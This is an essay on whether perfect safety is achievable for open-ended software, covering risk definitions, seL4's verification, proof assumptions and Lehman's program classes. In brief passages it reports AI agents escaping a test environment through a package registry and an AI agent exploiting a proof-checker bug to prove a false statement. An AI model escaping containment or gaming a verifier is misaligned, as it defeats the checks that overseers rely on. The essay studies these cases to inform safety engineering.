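# Whether perfect safety is achievable for open-ended software, and what approaching it can mean

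## The claim and the terms it uses

Perfectly safe software would never cause harm, however long people used it and whatever they used it for. Engineers who build a program for one fixed task can at least state what that would involve. But much of today's software, including operating systems, web browsers and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), has no fixed task and is used for problems its designers did not anticipate. In the revised text of *Gaming the future*, a book on cooperation and technology, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson (2022) deny that such software can have "perfect safety in general, even as an ideal to approach". They add that people can still organise cooperation between programs so that the risks of that cooperation fall systematically.

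Allison Duettmann is president and chief executive of the Foresight Institute, which Christine Peterson co-founded. The institute supports work on nanotechnology, biotechnology, AI and secure computing. Mark S. Miller has worked on secure programming for much of his career. The institute describes him as chief scientist of the software company Agoric and the main designer of E, a programming language that limits what each part of a program can do to the others. The institute's press published the book in 2022. Duettmann (2024) updated and simplified the text in *Gaming the Future*, a sequence of posts on the discussion site LessWrong dated 25 October. The denial of perfect safety comes from a passage about reducing the risks of cooperating, in the revision's fifth chapter, on digital defence.

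The three authors ask how civilisation can cooperate better, defend itself better, and do both once AI systems take part. Their answer is voluntary cooperation, in which every party is free to refuse. Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual*, a chapter of the earlier online version, explains that people with different goals have grounds to accept a change if at least one of them prefers the new situation and nobody prefers the old one. Programs cooperate too, as when a database calls a sorting routine to put a list in order. Each program keeps its inner workings behind a boundary, and requests pass through channels in that boundary. A cooperative architecture is a design for these boundaries and channels.

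This does not make Peterson, Miller and Duettmann pessimists about computer security. In an earlier paper, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, they treated trustworthy security as a precondition for reducing the dangers of advanced nanotechnology and AI. They also argued that most of the techniques for it had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, and that the main obstacle was getting people to adopt them.

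### Three statements

The chapter on digital defence contains three statements that could be true or false independently of one another.

Duettmann and colleagues say that a particular system can be perfect, although nobody can ever be certain that it is. Their candidate is seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of its security. They do not describe even a perfect system as having zero risk, because the people who rely on it always have some room for doubt.

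Software in general has to solve an open-ended set of new problems, each of which can introduce vulnerabilities, and cooperation between programs carries its own risks. The paper therefore gives up perfect safety as a general goal. Because this claim is about software in general, it is consistent with the paper's account of seL4. One component can do a fixed job perfectly while the software around it takes on new work.

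The rest of the claim is that designers can build cooperative architectures that systematically reduce the risks, chiefly by giving each program only the access its task needs and applying the same rule to the parts inside it.

Denying that there is an ideal is a much stronger claim than the common one that zero risk is unattainable. Many unattainable goals still give good guidance. A machinist can't cut a perfectly round wheel, but can measure how far a wheel departs from a circle and cut the next one closer. A risk that halves every year never reaches zero, but it eventually gets as close to zero as anyone could ask. In both cases people can describe the goal exactly and tell which of two attempts is closer to it.

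Duettmann and colleagues do not say what goes wrong with such a goal in open-ended software, and their sentence allows two readings. On the milder reading, the goal of zero risk is clear, but new problems keep the software from reaching it. Suppose that repairs remove half of the existing risk each year while new uses add one unit. Starting from 10 units, the risk falls to 6, then 4, 3 and 2.5, and it levels off at 2. On the stronger reading, there is no clear goal, because nobody can describe perfect safety for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

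The stated reason, that new problems can introduce vulnerabilities, directly supports the milder reading, but the stronger one needs a further argument about what a specification can cover. The difference matters in practice because engineers can work to lower a floor under the milder reading, while under the stronger one they have no target and would need another measure of progress.

### The terms, in one example

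Take a program that delivers files. Its user names a file and a recipient, and the program sends the recipient a copy.

A **specification** is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. For the delivery program, it might require that the recipient gets an exact copy within one minute, that no other file leaves the computer, and that nothing on the user's disk changes. A program is correct if it meets its specification, even if the specification is wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) therefore counts a service as failing either when the system departs from its specification or when the specification inadequately describes the system's purpose. For example, if the specification requires the program to use the first matching name in the address book, and the user knows two people called Kim, a correct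 program can send a salary list to the wrong one.

In the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, a **fault** is the cause of an error, an **error** is a wrong state of the system that may lead to failure, and a **failure** is the event in which the service goes wrong. For example, the programmer might set aside memory for file names of up to 255 characters and forget to check their length. The omission is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When the user sends a file with a longer name, the extra characters overwrite the recipient's address in memory. The overwritten address is an error. If the program looks up the address again before sending, the user notices nothing. Otherwise the file does not reach the recipient, which is a failure.

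A **vulnerability** is a fault in a system that lets something outside harm it, such as the missing length check. It causes an **accident** when an ordinary long name sends a file to the wrong address. In an **attack**, somebody exploits the fault on purpose. For example, an outsider sends the user a document whose overlong name ends in the outsider's own address, and when the user forwards it in one batch with a confidential contract, the contract goes to the outsider. The fault and its repair are the same in both cases, which is much of the reason Duettmann and colleagues treat bugs and attacks as one problem.

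However, a name will rarely form a working address by chance, whereas an attacker will look for one and can then use it against every copy of the program with almost no extra effort. The authors therefore advise designers to assume that somebody will eventually exploit any exploitable vulnerability.

**Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The definition in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, leaves open how to combine the two. The usual method is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results:

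R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a harm and h its size. Suppose that one delivery in 10,000 goes to the wrong person, at an average cost of €50, and that one in 10 million wipes the user's disk, at a cost of €20,000. The risk per delivery is then €0.005 plus €0.002, or €7,000 over a million deliveries. Such figures are rarely available for real software, and Duettmann and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to quantify the risks in their own argument. The formula also leaves out any harm that nobody has listed, however likely it is, and for open-ended software this limit matters more than the lack of figures.

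The term **safety property** comes from program verification, the mathematical checking of programs against specifications. It means a requirement that a specified bad event never happens, for example that no file leaves the computer unless the user named it. One unnamed file leaving the computer proves that the requirement was violated. A requirement that every named file eventually arrives is not a safety property, because a missing file could still arrive later.

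A safety property is much narrower than safety. A delivery program that never sends anything satisfies the property "never send a stray file", and so does one that sends the right files and then wipes the disk. Verifiers can add a property for each further bad event, but only if someone has thought of it.

**Safety** and **security** overlap but differ. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. They define security as a combination of confidentiality (nobody learns what they should not), integrity (nobody makes improper changes) and availability (the service is ready for those entitled to it). Suppose a hospital uses the delivery program to send dosage tables to its infusion pumps. If a software fault corrupts a table and a patient receives ten times the right dose, safety has failed without an attacker. If a stranger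 obtains a copy of the table, confidentiality has failed, though perhaps nobody is physically harmed. An attacker who alters the table breaches both safety and security. When Duettmann and colleagues write of "perfect safety" in a chapter on computer security, they evidently mean safety from both accidents and attacks.

An **open-ended system** is one whose users expect it to solve problems that its builders could not have listed when they built it. The delivery program is not open-ended, because every request has the same form and a short specification covers them all. An assistant that accepts the instruction "get these papers to whoever needs them" is much closer, because it has to work out who needs the papers, which papers those people may see, and what to do if the answers conflict.

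### Absolute safety and tolerable risk

Absolute safety would be freedom from every risk of harm, but international standards use a weaker definition. The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The older wording, in ISO/IEC (1990), was "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The change of adjective makes little difference, because the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. ISO/IEC confirmed that edition in July 2025, so its definition is current.

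The definition's great practical advantage is that a product can meet it. But it also makes safety relative to time and place. The risk from a program that sends files without encryption may once have been tolerable and may now be intolerable, even if its code has not changed, because attackers have better tools and users expect more. ISO/IEC therefore call for a review of the tolerable level when advances in technology or knowledge make improvements affordable. Avižienis and colleagues use a similar threshold for dependability, which they define as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

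ISO/IEC Guide 51 also warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It calls this a misunderstanding and restricts the word to protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. It recommends that drafters avoid the word where possible, and write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

The argument against perfect safety has less force when the goal is only tolerable risk, but part of the difficulty remains because the assessment covers only "recognised" hazards. Under Guide 51, an assessor first identifies a product's likely users, intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The assessor then identifies each hazard, estimates and evaluates the risk, and reduces any intolerable risk until it becomes tolerable. This is manageable for the delivery program, whose intended use fits in one sentence and whose foreseeable misuse includes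 mistakes such as picking the wrong Kim. An open-ended system's intended use has no clear limit, so the assessor cannot finish the list of hazards. A verdict of "tolerable" then applies only to the hazards recognised so far, and the next new task may add another.

Safety standards still use the idea of absolute safety. According to ISO/IEC, one way to set a tolerable risk is to weigh "the ideal of absolute safety" against what designers can achieve in practice. Nobody expects a product to reach that ideal, but designers can still work towards it. Duettmann and colleagues deny that perfect safety can serve even as a direction for software that keeps encountering new problems.

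Whether they are right depends on what "perfect" means for software, and on whether missing specifications, the limits of proof and testing, and the hazards of cooperation put perfect safety out of reach for open-ended systems. If perfect safety is out of reach, the remaining questions are how much restricting what each program can do will reduce the risk, and what "approaching" safety could mean without an ideal to approach.

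## Perfect software, and why nobody can be certain of it

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls a program perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long people use it. Critical failures are the events that safety analysis aims to prevent, such as an aircraft losing the ability to land safely. Bev Littlewood worked on software reliability at City University in London, and John Rushby worked on program verification at the research institute SRI International. They wanted a claim about software that engineers could support with proofs and safety assessors could use in their calculations.

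### Perfection, correctness and reliability

Software is correct if it follows its specification, and perfect if it never has a critical failure. Suppose that the file-delivery program's only critical failure is to send a file to the wrong person. The version that follows its specification and sends a salary list to the wrong Kim is then correct but imperfect. If the program never sends a file to the wrong person but sometimes takes 61 seconds when the specification allows a minute, it is perfect but incorrect. Rushby (2009) explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that a claim of perfection includes a judgement that the requirements are right.

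Engineers often express a program's reliability as the probability that it fails on a demand, meaning one occasion on which it has to act. A delivery program that sends one file in 10,000 to the wrong person has a failure probability of 0.0001, which better engineering may reduce to 0.00001. Unlike reliability, perfection has no degrees. The program is imperfect if a single file name would cause it to send a contract to the wrong person, even if nobody types that name in the first 10 million deliveries.

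An assessor can be 99% confident that a program is perfect, even though the program itself is either perfect or not. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same job with the same methods. The probability of perfection is the share of those programs that would never fail. This probability is lower for harder jobs and higher when the checking is more thorough.

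That confidence never reaches 100%. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, give two reasons. First, engineers have found bugs in many programs that had already been rigorously checked. Second, even a valid proof is about a mathematical description of the program, while users depend on a physical computer that has to meet their actual needs. Bertolino and Strigini still think that confidence above 90% is plausible for some critical software, such as an extensively checked program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and gives a yes-or-no answer.

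Confidence that software is perfect is valuable because it applies however much the software is used. Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system in a car model that sells a million units, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, or 3 billion trips in total. If the software fails once in a billion trips on average, the chance that the whole fleet avoids a failure is only about 5%. An assessor who is 99% sure that the software is perfect can put that chance at 99% or higher, for any number of trips. The weakness of the claim is that it sets no limit on how often the software would fail if it were imperfect. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, had a defect in its guidance system that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

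### Two meanings of "zero risk"

Littlewood and Rushby distinguish uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world. Even someone who knows a coin is fair can't predict the next toss, which is uncertainty of the first kind. Doubt about whether the coin is fair is the second kind, and more tosses help settle it. "Zero risk" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that a system will never cause harm, or that somebody knows for certain that it won't.

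Duettmann and colleagues use both meanings. They are referring to people's knowledge when they say that even a perfect system leaves room for doubt, and to the software itself when they say that new problems can introduce vulnerabilities. They then describe the total risk using the probability that each possible vulnerability is exploitable. This probability measures what the assessor doesn't know, since a given piece of code either has an exploitable flaw or doesn't.

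Suppose a program is perfect, but an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that it isn't, and failures would cost €1 million in total. The assessor would put the risk at up to €10,000. If a proof then reduces the assessor's doubt to 0.1%, that limit falls to €1,000, even though the program hasn't changed and was never going to fail.

People are uncertain about every program, even a tiny one with a proof, so uncertainty can't set open-ended software apart. If open-ended software has no ideal of perfect safety to approach, the reason must lie in the software and its tasks.

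### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain has two protection systems. Either can shut the reactor down, so protection is lost only if both fail. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to claim credibly that it has no faults, so its target was a failure probability of at most 0.001 per demand. The secondary system does much less and is hardwired, so it does not depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby saw that its simplicity might support a claim of perfection, and worked out how to combine such a claim with an ordinary failure probability.

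Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. If A works, the reactor shuts down. If B is perfect, the reactor also shuts down. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about that case, namely that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives an upper bound:

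P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

Whether B is perfect is a fact about its whole design, and it is the same on every demand. To somebody who already knows pA, the news that B has a flaw somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail this time. The two events are therefore independent, and their joint probability is a simple product:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

With Sizewell B's figure of 0.001 for A and an illustrative 0.01 for B, the bound is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. An assessor with a 1% doubt about the simple channel can still claim the pair is a hundred times safer than the complex channel alone.

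Engineers can't multiply two ordinary failure probabilities like this, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that two complex channels each fail on a random tenth of the hard demands, and that neither fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying gives one joint failure in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, because if one channel fails, the demand is hard and the other channel is more likely to fail too. To correct the product, an assessor would have to know how far the same demands are difficult for both channels, and Littlewood and Rushby note that this is usually unknown. Their bound avoids the problem by assuming that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails.

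In practice, nobody knows pA or pB either. Assessors have only beliefs about them, and one belief can affect the other. If A fails in testing, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less too. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developers did well (pA = 0.0001 and pB = 0.001) or badly (pA = 0.0019 and pB = 0.019). The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the two products is about 0.000018, nearly twice the earlier bound.

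Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that both channels share a fault, such as a misunderstood requirement. They count every such case as a certain failure, so the bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest 0.00001 for C, which matches a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about shared causes. The total is then about 0.00002. Improving the channels further helps very little. If pA and pB both fall to 0.0001, their product falls to one in 100 million, but the total stays just above 0.00001 because the doubts that the channels share remain.

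An Airbus A340 incident showed how two safeguards can share a fault. On 8 February 2005, two of the aircraft's engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The computer in use produced the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy.

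### How a proof covers every run

A test checks one run of a program, and a program may have infinitely many possible runs. A proof can cover them all by using an invariant, a property that stays true throughout every run. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) lists what the prover must show: the property holds in every starting state, every step preserves it, and it rules out the bad event.

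Suppose a program stores one whole number, which starts at 0. At each step, the user chooses whether to add 2 or multiply by 3. The bad event is that the number becomes 7. The user can go on choosing forever, so nobody can test every sequence. But the number is always even, because it starts even, and adding 2 to an even number or tripling it gives another even number. Since 7 is odd, the bad event can't happen in any sequence, however long.

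Finding the invariant is often the hard part. "The number is not 7" is true throughout every run, but it fails as an invariant because adding 2 to 5 gives 7. The prover needs a stronger property that also rules out 5. No general method finds a proof for every safe program, so Kang and Kim advise engineers to design critical software with its proof in mind from the beginning.

### seL4

seL4, the candidate for perfection that Duettmann and colleagues put forward, is a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and a microkernel reduces that part to a minimum. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. seL4 keeps programs apart and controls which of them can communicate. File systems, networking and device drivers (the software that operates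 hardware such as network cards) run outside it, as ordinary programs.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a central proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. For some versions, another proof shows that the machine code behaves as the C code does, so users need not trust the compiler. Further proofs show that the specified behavior stops one program from changing another's data without permission, learning its information or blocking its access to resources. The proofs also rule out whole classes of common bugs, including the kind that let an overlong file name overwrite the delivery program's memory.

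The first proof of the C code took 11 person-years, excluding work on reusable tools, according to Heiser. It needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, and the collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines. He says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as long takes a hundred times the work, unless engineers can divide it into parts and verify them separately. AI may reduce this work. Kang and Kim note that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check.

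Two proofs in 2026 filled important gaps. Proofcraft (2026), a company that the leaders of the seL4 verification founded, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August. In June it had proved the correctness of the kernel's real-time version on RISC-V processors. That version can guarantee processor time to urgent tasks, which matters in cars, for example. The coverage still depends on the processor and the chosen features:

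| Version of seL4 | Does the code match the specification? | Are integrity and confidentiality proved? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, basic version | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes, since June 2026 | No |
| Versions for several processor cores | No, work in progress | No |

Even for the best-covered version, the proofs hold only if the processor works as documented. If it is faulty, or if somebody physically disturbs it, Heiser writes, "all bets are off". The proofs also assume that a small amount of low-level code is correct. *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, July 2026) still lists the start-up code as unverified and notes that the proofs represent the processor's caches, its fast temporary memory, only in simplified form. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified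 Configurations* adds that the proofs leave out the hardware that controls which memory an attached device can reach. The proofs also do not rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns something from how long another takes.

The people who build a system on seL4 must also configure it correctly. If they give two supposedly isolated programs permission to write to each other's memory, the kernel will allow it. For some versions, a further proof covers a tool that sets up the permissions from a written description, but somebody still has to write that description correctly.

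### The record of seL4 and other verified software

Attackers have made little progress against seL4. Duettmann and colleagues report that a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, got no closer to finding an exploitable flaw. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2021, the American defence research agency DARPA invited people to steal a drone that ran on seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system. These trials complement the proofs because, as Rushby points out, people who test the security of verified systems target the assumptions behind the proofs. But the trials were short compared with the years that a deployed system has to withstand attack.

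The seL4 Foundation, which promotes the seL4 kernel and so has an interest in the result, reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period, the kernel's developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

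Research on compilers gave a similar result. In 2011 Yang and colleagues, whom the seL4 Foundation quotes, used a tool called Csmith to test whether C compilers produced wrong machine code. CompCert, which has a correctness proof, was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could not find such errors, even after about six years of processor time. They found bugs in the middle stage of translation in every other compiler, but none in CompCert's.

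In July 2026, seL4's developers fixed a serious fault that its proofs had not covered. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes how a program on some 32-bit Arm systems could make the kernel carry out cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer in use. The kernel did not check whether the page was still in use, and the operation crashed the whole system. Every earlier version had the fault. It affected verified versions too, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works. The same release fixed a leak between programs through a processor register on some Arm systems. That fault was also in an operation that the proofs assume works correctly.

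The crash shows that correct software can still be imperfect. The verified code met its specification, but a program with the right permissions could bring down the system, which is a critical failure for almost any user. seL4 was therefore imperfect in systems that gave untrusted programs those permissions, and for years nobody knew. Because perfection depends on a program's environment as well as its code, the same kernel may have been perfect for the jobs it did in systems built with the Foundation's two standard toolkits, which do not grant those permissions by default.

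Auditors have since examined more of the code that the proofs do not cover. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 fixed further problems in such code, including a number reported by the AI company Anthropic. Unverified versions have had worse faults. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a fix for one that could crash the kernel on some x86 systems and had been present since version 4.0.0.

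In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an AI system had confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in a single run, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each allowed a program already running on a computer to gain privileges it should not have. A kernel like Linux is about a thousand times as large as seL4, so comparing raw vulnerability counts reveals little about which was more carefully written. But the result suggests that assumptions and unverified code are becoming cheaper to attack, which makes it more important to know exactly what a proof covers.

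A proof about the kernel does not cover the programs that run on it. seL4 can stop a faulty network driver from damaging other programs, but it can't make the driver work. In a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

### What a safety proof depends on

Kang and Kim argue that after a proof, the remaining risk lies in four assumptions. The proof makes a deployed system safe only if the proof checker is sound, the underlying theory is consistent, the definitions express what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model matches the real system.

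A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, but checkers are programs and can have faults. In 2026, AI systems helped to find faults in one of the most widely trusted checkers, the kernel that checks every step of proofs written in the language Lean. Kang and Kim report that Lean 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug that an OpenAI model had helped to find. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI had reported after AI systems deliberately tried to break the checker. An OpenAI agent had used one of these three to build two working proofs of a false statement. This is as serious as a checker's fault can be, because proving a false statement creates a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including that an unsafe program is safe. seL4's proofs use a different checker, Isabelle/HOL.

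In 2009, Rushby ranked faults in the proof checker as the least of the main concerns. All the major checkers had contained faults, but he knew of no false result that had been used elsewhere. That ranking is less secure when an AI system writes the proof. A person who wants to know whether a program is safe gains nothing by fooling the checker, but an automated search for anything the checker will accept can produce an invalid proof that passes because of a bug. Two defences are to run the proof through a second, independent checker and to keep the trusted part of the checker small. The kernel of the checker HOL Light, for example, has about 400 lines and has been proved sound using a strengthened version of HOL Light.

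The theory used for the proof must also be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If a consistent theory proves that a bad event never happens, the claim is true. Otherwise, some run would reach the event after a finite number of steps, and the theory could prove this by working through the run, which would contradict the first proof. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a doubt remains. But every proof in the theory shares this one doubt, and logicians have studied it for about a century.

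The match between model and system is harder to establish, because it is a claim about the physical world. The cache fault in seL4 was a mismatch of this kind. Kang and Kim give the example of an isolated test environment that OpenAI's AI agents escaped in July 2026. The testers had treated a package registry in the environment as a way to fetch software, but the agents found that they could also make it send requests to other machines. The environment had no safety proof, but Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the testers' model would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

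Finally, the definitions have to express what people want. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, warns on its page *The Proof* that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Rushby considers this mismatch the largest hazard in verification itself. When researchers used software to check a number of formal specifications written without such help, most contained flaws. Rushby recommends testing a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and looking for counterexamples to statements that should not. For a verified channel whose probability of being imperfect may be at most about 0.0001, he proposes allotting roughly 0.00001 to faults in the checker and most of the rest to wrong or incomplete specifications.

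American Airlines Flight 903 had a monitor that worked as its designers had specified and still put the aircraft in danger. On 12 May 1997 the Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. The monitor was designed to treat any reading of a roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while as the pilots tried to recover.

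Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong standard for judging how well such a rule identifies the event it is meant to detect. The 40-degree rule works on an ordinary flight but fails in a stall, so it succeeds on some occasions and not on others. Engineers can hope to write a program that applies the rule perfectly, but they can only measure how reliably the rule itself detects the danger.

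## Open-ended systems and harms that no specification covers

The designers of the 40-degree rule knew what job their monitor had to do. But people give open-ended systems jobs that the builders never described, so nobody has written down what doing those jobs safely would involve. How much trouble this causes depends on how the system is open-ended.

### Four ways to be open

A system can be open in its inputs, what it can compute, its surroundings or the problems it has to solve. Only openness to new problems gives a reason to doubt that perfect safety has a definite meaning.

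A sorting routine accepts infinitely many lists, but its specification fits in one sentence: the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A single proof can cover every list, just as an invariant covers every run of a program.

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and a general-purpose one can carry out any computation its users can write down. Its own job is still fixed, because the programming language defines what each instruction must do. A system can also have open-ended uses without being able to run arbitrary programs. A telephone line computes nothing, but people use it for purposes no engineer listed. Phone companies can model connections and the statistics of calls, as Smith notes in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), but nobody could model what the callers will say.

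Tax law changes every year, so somebody has to revise a payroll program's specification. The program's task remains the same, though, and the revision mostly consists of new rates and rules.

An open-ended system takes on new problems, each with its own conditions of success and its own ways of doing damage. Suppose someone asks an assistant program to close a dead relative's online accounts. The assistant could close every account correctly and still delete the only copies of the family's photographs. A specification written for sending files or booking trains would not have covered the loss of photographs.

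### Lehman's classes

In the late 1960s, Meir Lehman began studying how large programs change by examining IBM's operating system OS/360. *Lehman's SPE-classification* (2017) summarises the classification he published in 1980, which groups programs by how they relate to the world. An S-type program has a complete specification, and meeting it is the only test of success. A P-type program finds approximate solutions to a problem that can be stated exactly but is impractical to solve exactly. Chess is the standard example, because the best move follows from the tree of all possible continuations, which is far too large to search. An E-type program automates a human activity and becomes part of the world it serves.

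| Program | Class | What a specification can settle | Where new problems come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | S | The whole task | Nowhere, while the task stays the same |
| Chess program | P | The rules and the meaning of "best move" | Positions where its shortcuts play badly |
| Web browser | E | File formats, separation between websites | Sites and uses that appear after release |
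| Operating system | E | File storage, separation between programs | Programs and devices that others build later |
| General assistant | E | The form of its permissions | Almost any request |

Lehman's E class is wider than the class of open-ended systems. The payroll program is in the E class, although few of the problems it handles are new. The browser and the operating system are more open-ended, and the assistant is even more so, because people want to use it for new problems.

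E-type programs also change the problems they were built to solve. Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, point out that installing and using a system alters the activity around it. For example, a navigation program that keeps sending drivers down a quiet street will make it busy. The specification then has to change, even if it was right at release.

A component can move from one class to another without any change to its code. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, describe S-type programs as the bricks of larger systems, which acquire E-type characteristics once they operate in the real world. They also note that any property a specification omits is implicitly a "don't care". Suppose a hospital uses the sorting routine to order patients by urgency. The specification doesn't cover ties, so the routine may put each new arrival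 ahead of equally urgent patients who came earlier and still meet its specification, even if one patient waits all night.

Lehman generalised this in his principle of software uncertainty, which states that the real-world outcome of running any E-type program is "inherently uncertain". Lehman and Ramil argue that every E-type program rests on infinitely many assumptions, because the real world has infinitely many properties, a specification can mention only finitely many, and leaving a property out amounts to assuming that it doesn't matter. Any of these assumptions can become false. Programmers who stored years as two digits assumed that their programs would not outlive the century, and the designers of control software for a particle accelerator could easily have ignored the pull of the moon.

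The argument shows that nobody can guarantee a good outcome, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. Even with infinitely many assumptions, the chance that any of them fails can be small. If the most likely failure has a probability of 0.5%, the next 0.25%, the next 0.125% and so on, the chance that at least one occurs is at most 1%. Lehman and Ramil accept that the likelihood may be small, and they recommend that developers record their assumptions and review them regularly, which would be pointless if the uncertainty could not be reduced. Their principle therefore supports the milder reading of Duettmann and colleagues' claim, that zero risk is a clear goal that software keeps falling short of.

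### Hewitt's open systems and a formal definition

In *The Challenge of Open Systems* (1985), the MIT computer scientist Carl Hewitt described another kind of openness. His open systems consist of parts that different people build and control. The parts keep running while they change, they hold conflicting information, and none of them oversees the whole. Hewitt argued that such systems can't rely on the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever is absent from the records is false. That rule works for a railway timetable, because a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but it fails for a list of hazards, because a hazard that isn't listed can still hurt someone.

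Hewitt's openness is about who knows and controls what. A formal definition by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, is about novelty. Their system produces a sequence of items, which may be designs, strategies or anything else, and an observer tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the items up to t, and E for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

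Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning, some later item will always be harder to predict than the ones before. Learnability means that seeing more items always helps the observer predict later ones. For example, an observer might predict the twentieth item with an error of 3 after seeing ten items, and with an error of 2 after seeing fifteen.

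Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random noise. It fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise finds nothing new in it. If somebody keeps switching the set to arbitrary, unrelated channels, everything is new, but learnability fails because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The Go-playing program AlphaGo meets both conditions for human experts, and so is open-ended within a single game, because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from.

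The definition covers what a system produces, but the argument about safety depends on what people ask the system to do. A browser invents nothing, yet its users keep finding new uses for it. For the same reason, Hughes and colleagues' 2024 judgement that the foundation models of the time (large AI models trained on broad data) were not open-ended has little bearing on safety. They based that judgement on the models' fixed training data, and they allowed that material supplied during use could invalidate their reasoning.

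A system that is open-ended in this sense keeps producing novel behavior, so engineers cannot write a final list of its hazards, and a hazard analysis they never revise will become a worse guide to what the system does. Because the behavior is also learnable, each revision based on experience makes the next surprise easier to foresee.

### The argument from missing specifications

The stronger reading, on which open-ended software has no clear ideal of perfect safety, still needs an argument. Lehman's point about omissions suggests one:

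1. Perfect safety has definite content only relative to a complete account of the harms to avoid.
2. New problems bring harms that any account written beforehand leaves out.
3. An open-ended system keeps meeting new problems.
4. Perfect safety for an open-ended system therefore has no fixed content.

The first premise holds for perfect safety as a target of proof or measurement, but the concept itself doesn't need a list of harms. The rule "Never do anything that the people affected would rightly regard as harm" is meaningful and applies to every task, including tasks nobody has thought of. People can often apply it after the event, but engineers can't prove that a program obeys it, or check a test run against it, until somebody decides what counts as harm in the task at hand. Smith asks whether a correct program should satisfy the technician's intention or what people would say, with twenty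 years of hindsight, that somebody should have intended.

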